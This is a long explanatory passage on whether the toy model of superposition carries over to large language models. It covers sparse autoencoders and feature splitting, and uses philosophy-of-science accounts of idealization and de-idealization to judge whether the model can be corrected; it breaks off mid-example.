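# Where the Toy Model of Superposition Failed in Large Language Models, and Whether It Can Be Corrected

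## What did the toy model of superposition assume?

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input, called features, than it has dimensions, by assigning them overlapping directions. The hypothesis comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal numbers, and it underlies much of that field's work on large language models. In 2022 a team from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard University built networks small enough to show superposition from start to finish. Researchers then built a tool based on the idea and applied it to language models. They found things that the small networks had given little reason to expect: features that split, features that fail to activate, errors that remain when the tool is made bigger, and features that form circles and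 curves. Researchers now disagree about whether these findings correct a useful simplification or count against it, and the answer depends a good deal on what the simplification was.

### Features, neurons and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation with m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions. In many layers, each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron.

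A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". No definition is generally accepted. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second, properties that people understand, would exclude any that no one has noticed yet, such as chemistry that a network may rely on to predict protein structures. They wrote with the third in mind, properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

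Few neurons in language models stand for just one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Superposition would explain them as the result of a network having more features to represent than neurons. A language model has information about many moderately famous people, presumably more than it has neurons, and people are only one kind of thing it has to represent. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction if it accepts some overlap. When features' directions overlap, a readout of one also picks up a false signal from any others that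 are active. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if a network stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions do not overlap and no information is lost. Random initialization can also produce polysemantic neurons in networks that have enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Superposition is a claim about feature directions, so checking for it requires knowing those directions.

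### The model

This is why the 2022 team made its own features. Let x be a list of n feature values. Each value xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The toy model squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The activation h is therefore a sum of directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. To read the features back, the model uses the same directions: it takes the dot product of h with each column, adds a constant from b, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Written out for one feature, the readout is

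x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the model is linear and represents only the m most important features, each in its own dimension, however sparse the data. Representing another feature would lower one part of the loss but add at least as much through interference.

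Elhage and colleagues sort inputs by the number of active features to show how the ReLU changes the tradeoff between representing more features and limiting interference. When features are very sparse, almost all inputs have at most one active feature. If one feature is active, the outputs for the others should be zero. When their directions make an obtuse angle with the active one, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it completely. If the interference is positive but small, a slightly negative bias b pushes it below zero, so the ReLU removes it too, but the bias also slightly reduces the output for the active feature.

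In one example, the model has five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. On dense data, it stores the two most important features at right angles and ignores the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions or 80 in 20, behave similarly.

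The changes between these arrangements are abrupt. To isolate one, the team trained models with two features and a single dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied how often features were active, from every input to one in a hundred. The second feature ends up in one of three states: it is not represented, it has the dimension to itself, or it shares the dimension with the first feature, pointing in the opposite direction. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and where the curves cross, the best solution switches abruptly from one arrangement to another. The team called this a phase change, by analogy with ice and water.

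Then there is the geometry. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, one can ask what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature alone in its dimension scores 1, and one of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1), or ½. In the trained models the scores bunch at particular fractions: ½ for pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅖ for pentagons, ⅜ for square antiprisms. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to stay far apart. Elhage and colleagues found this almost "too elegant to be true" and thought it partly a quirk of their set-up.

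The caution in "Toy Models of Superposition" about the details of its results seems right. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, so it is well established that superposition occurs in these models. But the Redwood group found that the phase diagram looks quite different when another activation function replaces the ReLU. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias b, and found a further regime in which both features point the same way and the model confuses them.

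### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability p, independently of the other. The first feature points in the positive direction and the second in the negative, so the activation is the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The readouts are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

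| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Readout of f₁ | Readout of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row goes wrong: the two features cancel, and the readout reports neither. The mean squared error on each feature is therefore p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the readout explains is

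R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

If each feature is on with probability p = 0.01, R² is about 0.99, so one number carries two features almost perfectly. R² approaches 1 as p shrinks. If the dimension instead represents only the first feature and the model always guesses zero for the second, the total error is p, compared with 2p² when the features share the dimension. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

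Without the ReLU, f₁ can only be predicted from h with a straight line. The covariance of f₁ and h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is twice that, so the squared correlation is ½. The best line therefore explains only half of the variance in f₁ for every p, and greater sparsity does not help. As the table shows, the prediction should stay at zero when h falls from 0 to −1, but a line that rises between 0 and 1 must also keep falling below 0. A linear probe (a straight-line test of whether some property can be read from an activation) would score poorly here even though the feature is present, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

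A nonlinear readout has limits too. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no readout can tell them apart. Allowing at most two of the three primaries at once removes the ambiguity, but the scheme can then no longer represent salmon.

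The same work proves when the ReLU readout can identify which features are active, assuming each feature is either on or off. If the feature directions are suitably spread and features switch on at random, the readout very probably finds the active set as long as the average number of active features stays below the order of m/log n. If it has to succeed on every possible combination of active features, the safe number drops to the order of √m. The picture is therefore mathematically consistent under its assumptions, but these proofs don't establish whether language models satisfy them.

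### The assumptions

The 2022 paper names three major assumptions about its data: features are sparse, there are more of them than neurons, and they differ in importance. Later summaries in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) and by Ivanitskiy and colleagues list only the first two. The set-up also makes other assumptions, which are easy to overlook because they are part of the notation. Evidence from language models has since challenged these the most.

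1. The researcher knows the features in advance. The team generated x, so it knew how many features there were and the value of each on every input. For a real network there is no such answer key, which is why the team turned to toy models in the first place.
2. Each feature is one-dimensional. It is a single number that says how strongly a property is present. A compass bearing, which has no "more" or "less" and returns to its starting point, does not fit this format unless one breaks it up into several features. The paper leaves the question of multi-dimensional features to an appendix.
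3. The encoding is linear. Features may be complicated functions of the text, but the activation is a plain weighted sum of their directions.
4. Features are sparse, and in most of the experiments equally so.
5. In the basic setting, features are independent. Whether one is active says nothing about whether another is.

Elhage and colleagues argued for linearity, noting that most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps and that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in one step. They also built a counterexample, a scheme that packs two numbers into one by rounding the first and storing the second in the leftover decimal places. They doubted that networks use such schemes widely, because the schemes seem hard to learn and the network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them.

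Some evidence supported the assumption that features are represented linearly. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. A nonlinear probe could recover the state of the board from the model's activations but a linear probe could not, which looked like a counterexample to linearity. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, suggested that the model might be using different features. Nanda then found that a linear probe works well if it classifies pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Olah's prediction went against the evidence available at the time, and it was correct. But the case also shows that the assumption is awkwardly flexible. The paper concedes that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes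 the features to be, so anyone who finds an apparent failure of linearity can always look for other features, and sometimes, as with Othello, will find them.

The team itself relaxed the last assumption by training models on features that always occur together and on features that never do. Features that occur together tend to settle at right angles, so they interfere little with each other even when the model as a whole is crowded. If there is no room for that, they lie side by side. If there is even less room, two of them merge, and the model stores only their scaled sum, (a + b)/√2, and loses the difference between them. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, where interference does the least harm. The team thought real features would be correlated and unequal, and said it was far from having a full theory of such cases.

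"Toy Models of Superposition" made only limited claims about real networks. Its models agreed with earlier observations of polysemantic neurons, for instance that an image-recognition network has more of them in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. The paper expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but was much less sure about the geometry. Overall, it called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and listed the realism of the toy models among its open questions.

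### From a picture to a method

If language models store features in superposition, researchers would like to recover them. "Toy Models of Superposition" outlined three approaches: train networks without superposition, find the feature directions after training, or combine the two. The second became standard, and its main tool is the sparse autoencoder.

The toy model starts with features and compresses them into an activation. A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end. It is a separate network, trained on a large collection of activations from a language model, and it passes each activation a through a much wider layer and back:

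f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. It produces a list f of N numbers, where N is usually many times m. Each entry is a latent, and on any one token most latents should be zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, one per latent, each scaled by its latent's value. Together the directions form a dictionary. Training minimizes

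‖a − â‖² + λΣᵢfᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Designers usually fix the length of the decoder directions, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

People evaluate a trained dictionary by its L0 and its fraction of variance unexplained. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. It is zero when reconstruction is perfect and one when it is no better than always guessing the average activation. Lowering λ improves reconstruction by letting more latents fire, so people compare dictionaries at equal L0 or plot one number against the other.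 To judge whether a latent means anything, they read the passages on which it fires, test how well a description in words predicts its firing, or change its value and see how this affects the language model's output.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the research company Conjecture, ran an early trial of sparse autoencoders and described it in another comment published by Elhage and colleagues. They made activations from sparse combinations of known features, and a sparse autoencoder recovered features almost identical to the originals. Their first results on activations from a small language model were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or had trained too briefly.

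*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes this progression from a hypothesis to a toy test to a practical tool as an example for the field to follow. The account is fair as history, but the two toy results provide less evidence than the tool needs. One shows that a network trained on sparse features will store them in superposition. The other shows that a sparse autoencoder can recover features from data made to fit the autoencoder's assumptions.

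Using a sparse autoencoder also requires assuming that sparsity is enough to identify the true features. In the toy model, the features are already known, and sparsity is a property of the data that explains why it helps for features to share dimensions. A sparse autoencoder uses sparsity to choose among the many ways of writing an activation as a sum of directions, so the user has to assume that the sparsest way is also the one the language model uses.

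An L1 penalty can favour a latent for a combination of features, whether or not the language model uses that combination as a single feature. Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular directions of length one, and both are active with value 1 on many tokens. A dictionary with one latent for each feature has a penalty of 2λ on those tokens. If the dictionary also has a latent for the diagonal between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation with that latent alone, at a value of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, and L0 falls from 2 to 1.

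Shi and colleagues distinguish finding the directions of features from reading the values of features whose directions are already known. Accurate reconstruction does not show that a method has found the right directions. They cite a result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

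The method also brought in smaller assumptions. Researchers have to choose N, but no one knows how many features a language model has, a difficulty that Elhage and colleagues foresaw. The encoder uses a single linear map and a ReLU to decide which latents are active, while the classical algorithms for recovering sparse signals solve a new optimization problem for every input and can handle more crowded cases. The decoder can only add up directions, so anything in the activation that does not have that form must either end up in the error or be pieced together from several latents.

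## What would count as correcting an idealization, and what would count as being stuck?

Some of these assumptions are probably false of language models, but that alone is no objection to them. Scientists put falsehoods into models on purpose. An astronomer computing the Earth's orbit, for example, can treat the planet as a single point. Philosophers of science call such a deliberate falsehood or simplification an idealization, and they call relaxing it de-idealization. They disagree about whether an idealization is good only if scientists can relax it. This matters for superposition because a circular feature or a persistent reconstruction error can look like a reason for routine correction on one account and a sign of failure on another.

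### Bohr's atom

Ernan McMullin gave the standard account in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). Scientists leave out complications so that they can calculate, and add them back later. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he studied motion with as little resistance as he could arrange and assumed that what remained made little difference.

McMullin's main example is the model of the hydrogen atom that Niels Bohr published in 1913. An electron circles the nucleus as a planet circles the sun, but only certain orbits are possible, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with energies

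Eₙ = −hcR/n²

where h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and R is the Rydberg constant. When the electron drops from orbit n to a lower orbit m, the atom emits light of wavelength λ, with 1/λ = R(1/m² − 1/n²). Spectroscopists had already measured R. Bohr calculated it from the mass and charge of the electron, h and c, and the two values agreed to three figures.

Physicists knew from the start that parts of this picture were wrong. It treats the nucleus as still, as if it were infinitely heavy. The electron obeys Newton's mechanics, although in the lowest orbit it moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light, fast enough for relativity to matter slightly. It also emits no light while it stays in one orbit, although classical physics requires a circling charge to radiate. McMullin added circular orbits to the list, but Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, note that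 Bohr had allowed for ellipses and used circles because the choice doesn't affect the calculation for a single electron.

The first correction came within months. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the constant for ionized helium, which also has a single electron, is about 4.0016 times the one for hydrogen, whereas Bohr's model gave exactly 4. Bohr then let the nucleus move, which replaces the electron's mass m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. The ratio becomes 4.00163.

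In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld brought in relativity and elliptical orbits. To a first approximation, his energies are

E(n, k) = −(hcR/n²)[1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − ¾)]

where k runs from 1 to n and describes the shape of the orbit (k = n is a circle), and α is about 1/137. In Bohr's model all orbits with the same n have the same energy. In Sommerfeld's they differ slightly: the two orbits with n = 2 are apart by about one part in 75,000. Lines in the spectrum that look single should therefore consist of several lines very close together, a pattern called fine structure. In May 1916 Friedrich Paschen told Sommerfeld that he could confirm the pattern predicted for ionized helium. And if the electron's speed is negligible next to that of light, α² goes to zero, the bracket becomes 1, and Bohr's formula comes back.

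McMullin drew two conclusions from such cases. First, the corrections are not ad hoc, because the model itself suggests them. Anyone who knew that the electron was fast knew where relativity ought to come in. Second, the corrections would not work unless the original model had been roughly right about the structure of the atom. He thought this was perhaps the strongest argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true.

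The historical record gives less support to the second conclusion. In *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style* (2017), Schindler examines the Bohr–Sommerfeld case in detail and concludes that it does not support McMullin's argument. In *Theoretical Fertility without Novel Success* (2018), Schindler adds that the model's ability to absorb anomalies should not be attributed to de-idealization at all. Physicists still use Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen, but they now derive it from quantum mechanics and electron spin. His model had no spin, and it assumed definite orbits, which quantum mechanics does not have. This textbook example of successful correction also got stuck about a decade later, because no further correction could make the model fit some measurements, such as the spectrum of ordinary helium, which has two electrons. Luo and Chua, citing the historian Helge Kragh, say these persistent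 discrepancies were a major reason physicists abandoned the model, even before Schrödinger's theory was available to replace it.

### Idealizations that nobody plans to remove

McMullin's account fits only some idealizations. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes the three by the modeller's ultimate goal and by what justifies the distortion.

| Kind | Aim | Justification |
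|---|---|---|
| Galilean | A complete and accurate representation, in the end | The full problem is too hard to calculate for now |
| Minimalist | A model of only those causes that make a difference | Isolating these causes is what explains the phenomenon |
| Multiple-models | Several incompatible models, with no single best one expected | Goals such as precision and generality trade off against each other |

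Boyle's gas law is a minimalist case. It ignores collisions between molecules, and there is no reason to add them back because at low pressure they would not change its predictions. Weisberg's example of multiple-models idealization is the US National Weather Service, which forecasts better with three inconsistent models than with any one of them. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* (2018), argues that the minimalist category is too minimal and that the multiple-models category misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important way scientists use many models at once.

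Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, add a fourth kind of idealization. Animals of the same species often hold back when they fight, and biologists used to think this restraint could evolve only for the good of the group. In the Hawk–Dove game, hawks fight until they win or are injured, and doves retreat if attacked. Winning raises an animal's fitness by V and an injury lowers it by C, with C greater than V. When two hawks meet, each gets (V − C)/2 on average. Two doves get V/2 each on average, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks is V/C, so restraint can survive through individual selection alone. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and it describes no actual species. Rohwer and Rice argue that it doesn't need to, because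 the question was only how restraint could evolve through individual selection.

The toy model of superposition can be read this way too. It showed that a network can store five features in two dimensions, and no discovery about language models will change that. But on this reading, it provides little support for sparse autoencoders. Researchers who use them on language models need something closer to the Galilean reading, in which the simple model is approximately right and later models will be more accurate.

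### Can the simplifications be undone?

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) point out in *Deidealization* that scientists often never removed the details their model lacks. They tend to start with something already simple, perhaps a template borrowed from another field, so they have no fuller picture to return to when they want to add details. The same is true of the toy model, which Elhage and colleagues did not build by simplifying a language model.

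Knuuttila and Morgan use examples from economics to distinguish four kinds of work in de-idealizing a model. Recomposing means putting back causes that the model left out. These may depend on one another and on causes already in the model, so adding them changes the existing parts of the model, and influences that are negligible separately may matter together. Reformulating means changing the mathematics. For example, a standard model of saving has two generations, workers and retirees, and adding children would make it more realistic but harder to handle. In other models, the equations don't work without an unrealistic assumption.

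Concretizing gives an abstract concept a definite content. For example, health economists turned "utility" into quality-adjusted life years, which weight years of life by state of health. Concretizing can be harder than it looks. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave his ideal economic agent perfect knowledge and foresight, and he later remarked that such an agent was really a slot machine, without intelligence. Making it realistic would mean giving it the power to reason, which is much more work than adding some uncertainty about prices. Finally, situating fits a model to a particular case. A model of behaviour that works for an anti-poverty programme in one place may fail in another and need refitting.

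Of the four, concretizing looks the most awkward for superposition. Changing how sparse the features are means changing a number in the toy model, but letting a feature be a circle changes what "feature" means, and therefore what it means to count features or to say that two of them interfere. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that there is no precise way to talk about degrees of idealization. Their conclusion seems too strong if it rules out comparing two models on one specified point, but it is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is simply more realistic than another.

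In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) rejects an assumption behind most defences of idealization, that a good model has a true part that accounts for its success and a false part that distorts only irrelevant features. For example, the derivation of the ideal gas law (PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of n moles of gas) assumes that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on each other and have statistically independent velocities. These assumptions allow physicists to use the statistics of the bell curve. The derivation fails without them, so one cannot remove them and point to a true part that remains.

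Idealizations also distort things that matter. Under the Hardy–Weinberg law in genetics, if two variants of a gene have frequencies p and q, the three possible pairs occur with frequencies p², 2pq and q² in every later generation. The law assumes an infinite population, but chance shifts the frequencies in every finite one. Rice accepts that such models explain things, and suggests that they do so because very different systems can share the same pattern of dependence between a few quantities. If Rice is right, it is a mistake to go through the toy model's assumptions one by one and ask which hold in language models.

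Angela Potochnik (2017) argues that many idealizations are permanent. Luo and Chua quote her as saying that scientists often don't aim for greater accuracy. A distortion may make the core causal influences easier to represent, or the limits of computers and human understanding may rule out anything more accurate. She also finds that scientists put little effort into showing that what they left out was unimportant. Still, in an earlier paper that Rice quotes, she requires an explanation to account for all the significant causal influences on an event.

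### A weaker demand

Luo and Chua think these critics have refuted a claim that nobody needs, that an idealized model can be turned back into a complete representation of its target. No complete representation of an atom or a gas has ever been available, so justifying a model cannot depend on recovering one. It is enough, they argue, to show that the model is close to a less idealized one in the respects that matter for some purpose and within a stated range, even if the less idealized model contains falsehoods too. They describe three procedures for showing this.

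Intra-model de-idealization varies a parameter. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

adds a term for the attraction between molecules (a) and one for the space they occupy (b). When both are zero it turns into the ideal gas law. One mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in 22.4 litres has a pressure about half a percent below the ideal value, according to this equation. In a single litre, the difference is about 12%. So one can say where the ideal law is safe without settling which part of it is true, and to that extent Rice's objection loses its force. But this takes a parameter to vary. Luo and Chua agree with Rice that some assumptions are too entangled to be adjusted one at a time, and some limits are not smooth.

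Inter-model de-idealization compares models that no parameter connects. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, points where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the singularities resulted from the assumed symmetry. From 1965, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved, without assuming symmetry, that some paths through spacetime come to an end under quite general conditions. This is a different definition of a singularity, and the two definitions do not always coincide, but Luo and Chua consider them continuous enough to show that singularities were not an artefact of the symmetry. Luo and Chua also allow similar comparisons between fields, for example between gravitational and electromagnetic waves.

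Measurement de-idealization uses the record of predictions and measurements to check whether a model's residual shrinks as scientists refine the model. The residual is the part of the data that the model's recognized causes leave unexplained, and it should shrink across many kinds of measurement. For example, a first calculation from Newton's law of gravitation gave only half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut closed the gap by carrying the calculation one step further, which vindicated both the law and the extra step.

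Another of Luo and Chua's cases is the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of units that each point up or down. Physicists came to use it for gases near the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Older theories gave a value of 3 for one exponent, the Ising model gave about 5.2, and experiments suggested 4.2, so on that number alone the Ising model was hardly better. Luo and Chua base their argument on later work, in which refinements of the model and better experiments brought the predicted and measured values closer together.

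This account may make justification too easy, because "close" and "more realistic" depend on context, and a researcher can usually find some respect in which two models agree. Luo and Chua concede that a stricter reader might not count measurement or comparison between fields as de-idealization. They answer that what is close enough for a given purpose is a fact about the world, not a matter of taste. That seems right, but only if researchers fix the purpose and the range before they look at the results.

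### Lakatos on stalling

None of this gives a criterion for when to give up. Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, judged research programmes, his term for series of theories that develop over time. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to abandon, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change instead when something goes wrong. It also has a plan for building more complicated models. Schindler observes that Lakatos describes this plan vaguely, but that his examples look just like McMullin's de-idealization. In one, Newton first treated the sun as infinitely heavy and the planets as points, then let the sun and planets share a centre of gravity and gave the planets a size.

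Lakatos considered it normal to change the belt to save the core. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of them correct, and degenerating if they only explain facts that others have already found. Chris Olah's suggestion that the Othello model used different features was progressive in this sense because it saved the assumption of linearity and came before Neel Nanda's successful probe. It would have counted for much less if Olah had made it after seeing the result.

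The standard is hard to apply while research is going on, because Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme could recover and set no deadline for recovery. His account is therefore more useful for describing a stall than for predicting one.

### Four tests

None of these authors proposes the following tests as a set. This report put them together from their arguments, and each test has opponents.

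1. **The correction recovers the old result as a special case.** This rests on McMullin and on Luo and Chua's intra-model procedure. A richer model of superposition should give back the opposite pairs and pentagons when its features are independent, sparse and one-dimensional. Rice would reject the test for models whose assumptions cannot be adjusted separately, and Knuuttila and Morgan because it treats correction as a reversal. Luo and Chua would not insist on it either, since their black hole case has no such limit.

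2. **The correction predicts something new.** This is Lakatos's test. "New" can mean unknown at the time, but the philosopher John Worrall's weaker condition is more practical: nobody used the result in devising the correction. McMullin would not require it. He thought that absorbing an anomaly counts for at least as much, provided that the model itself suggests how. Bohr let the nucleus move in order to answer Fowler, so that correction does poorly here, and it was still a good one.

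3. **The correction can be combined with the others.** McMullin expected scientists to add complications back gradually, which only works if the additions are compatible, and Knuuttila and Morgan explain why they may not be. In Bohr's atom they were: one can put the moving nucleus into Sommerfeld's formula and keep both improvements. For superposition, an account of curved features that works only if features are uncorrelated would fail. Rice would expect many good models to fail as well, and anyone content with Weisberg's multiple models would see no need to combine them.

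4. **The gap to the real system shrinks.** This is Luo and Chua's measurement procedure, and Knuuttila and Morgan also value residuals as clues to what a model has left out. Potochnik would deny that a smaller gap is always the goal. McMullin would worry that a model can fit the data through corrections that have no theoretical basis. For dictionaries, reconstruction error alone is not enough to measure the gap, since it can be low even when the latents are wrong.

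A correction can pass all four tests and still be wrong. Sommerfeld's relativistic correction of 1916 did well on all of them, but the orbits it described do not exist. Failing one test does not rule a correction out either, as the moving nucleus shows. The case for calling a line of research stuck is strongest when the failures occur together and persist: each correction fits the anomaly that prompted it but predicts nothing else, the corrections cannot be used together, and the remaining error does not shrink. Even then, the criticism applies only to research that aimed for a more accurate model, not to research that asked only whether superposition is possible.

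## Why does one feature become many when the dictionary grows?

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to guess how wide to make its dictionary. In a wider dictionary, several more specific latents often replace a single latent from a narrower one, which is called feature splitting. If the narrow dictionary had only missed some features, the wider one would keep the same latents and add more. Researchers saw feature splitting as soon as they tried sparse autoencoders on language models.

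### Base64

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports latents that fired on apostrophes in particular contexts. According to Shi and colleagues, Cunningham's team interpreted these latents as finer units, each with a single meaning. The name "feature splitting" comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which describes dictionaries of several widths trained on a one-layer language model.

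The best example in "Towards Monosemanticity" is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on all base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three for base64. One tended to fire on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it responded strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

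At least some of this looks like real structure. The digit latent raises the probability of another digit much less than the letter latent does. Bricken and colleagues suggest this is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is not followed by another digit. Distinguishing digits from letters is therefore useful for predicting the next token.

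Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the model's output would have similar directions. A narrow dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so one latent covers a whole cluster. On this view, a dictionary's width sets how finely it divides the clusters, and choosing the wrong width does little harm. They also thought the theory behind the toy model was missing something important, because the toy model had included features that occur together but none that also have similar effects on the output.

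As evidence, they pointed out that split latents promote different words. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for "the" in machine-learning texts promotes "dataset" and "classifier". But the same difference would appear if the model had one feature for "the" and another for machine learning, and the dictionary had a single latent for the two together. The narrow latent would then not correspond to any single feature in the model.

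### How training can produce compounds

A sparsity penalty favours latents for such compounds, as the example of two perpendicular features and a latent for their diagonal showed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them fire for each coloured shape. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, which is sparser because only one fires at a time, but leaves no latent for "blue" by itself.

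*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a related result for the L1 penalty, which sums the latents' values. Two perpendicular directions are enough to reconstruct every point in a plane, but adding a third direction in that plane, such as the diagonal, still lowers the loss. The proof does not cover TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of latents instead of using a penalty.

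Other splits don't worsen the objective under either method. Suppose a feature is active with value 1 on 100 tokens. One latent can fire on all of them, or two latents with the same direction can fire on 50 each. The reconstruction, the penalty and the number of active latents are the same on every token, so an objective computed one token at a time has the same value for both dictionaries. *C²R* (2026) makes this point and proposes an extra penalty computed across a batch of tokens: the square root of each latent's summed squared activations, added up over latents. This penalty is √100 = 10 for the single latent and 2√50, about 14, for the pair. It discourages splitting, but it would also discourage a split that the language model really makes.

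One can also try to say when a compound is worth having. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) considers two on-off features, A and B, and a dictionary that replaces them with three latents that never fire together: A alone, B alone, and both. L0 always falls. The paper proposes to judge dictionaries by description length instead, meaning the number of bits it takes to write the latents down. In a simplified version that records only whether each latent is on, and encodes each latent separately, the comparison looks like this when A and B are each on 10% of the time:

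| How A and B occur | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Together 9% of the time, each alone 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

So description length favours the compound only if the features tend to occur together. That seems sensible, but description length is a standard for economical description, and a language model may not store its features in the most economical way.

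### Two clusters and a thousand latents

These arguments show that training could produce spurious splits. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a case where the right answer is known. Each data point has 100 coordinates. A coin flip picks one of two centres, μ or −μ, each at distance 2 from the origin, and independent noise with variance 1 is then added to every coordinate. Apart from the noise, points differ only in which centre they came from, so a good dictionary would have two latents, one pointing at each centre. A sparse autoencoder with only two latents finds them for a suitable range of penalty weights.

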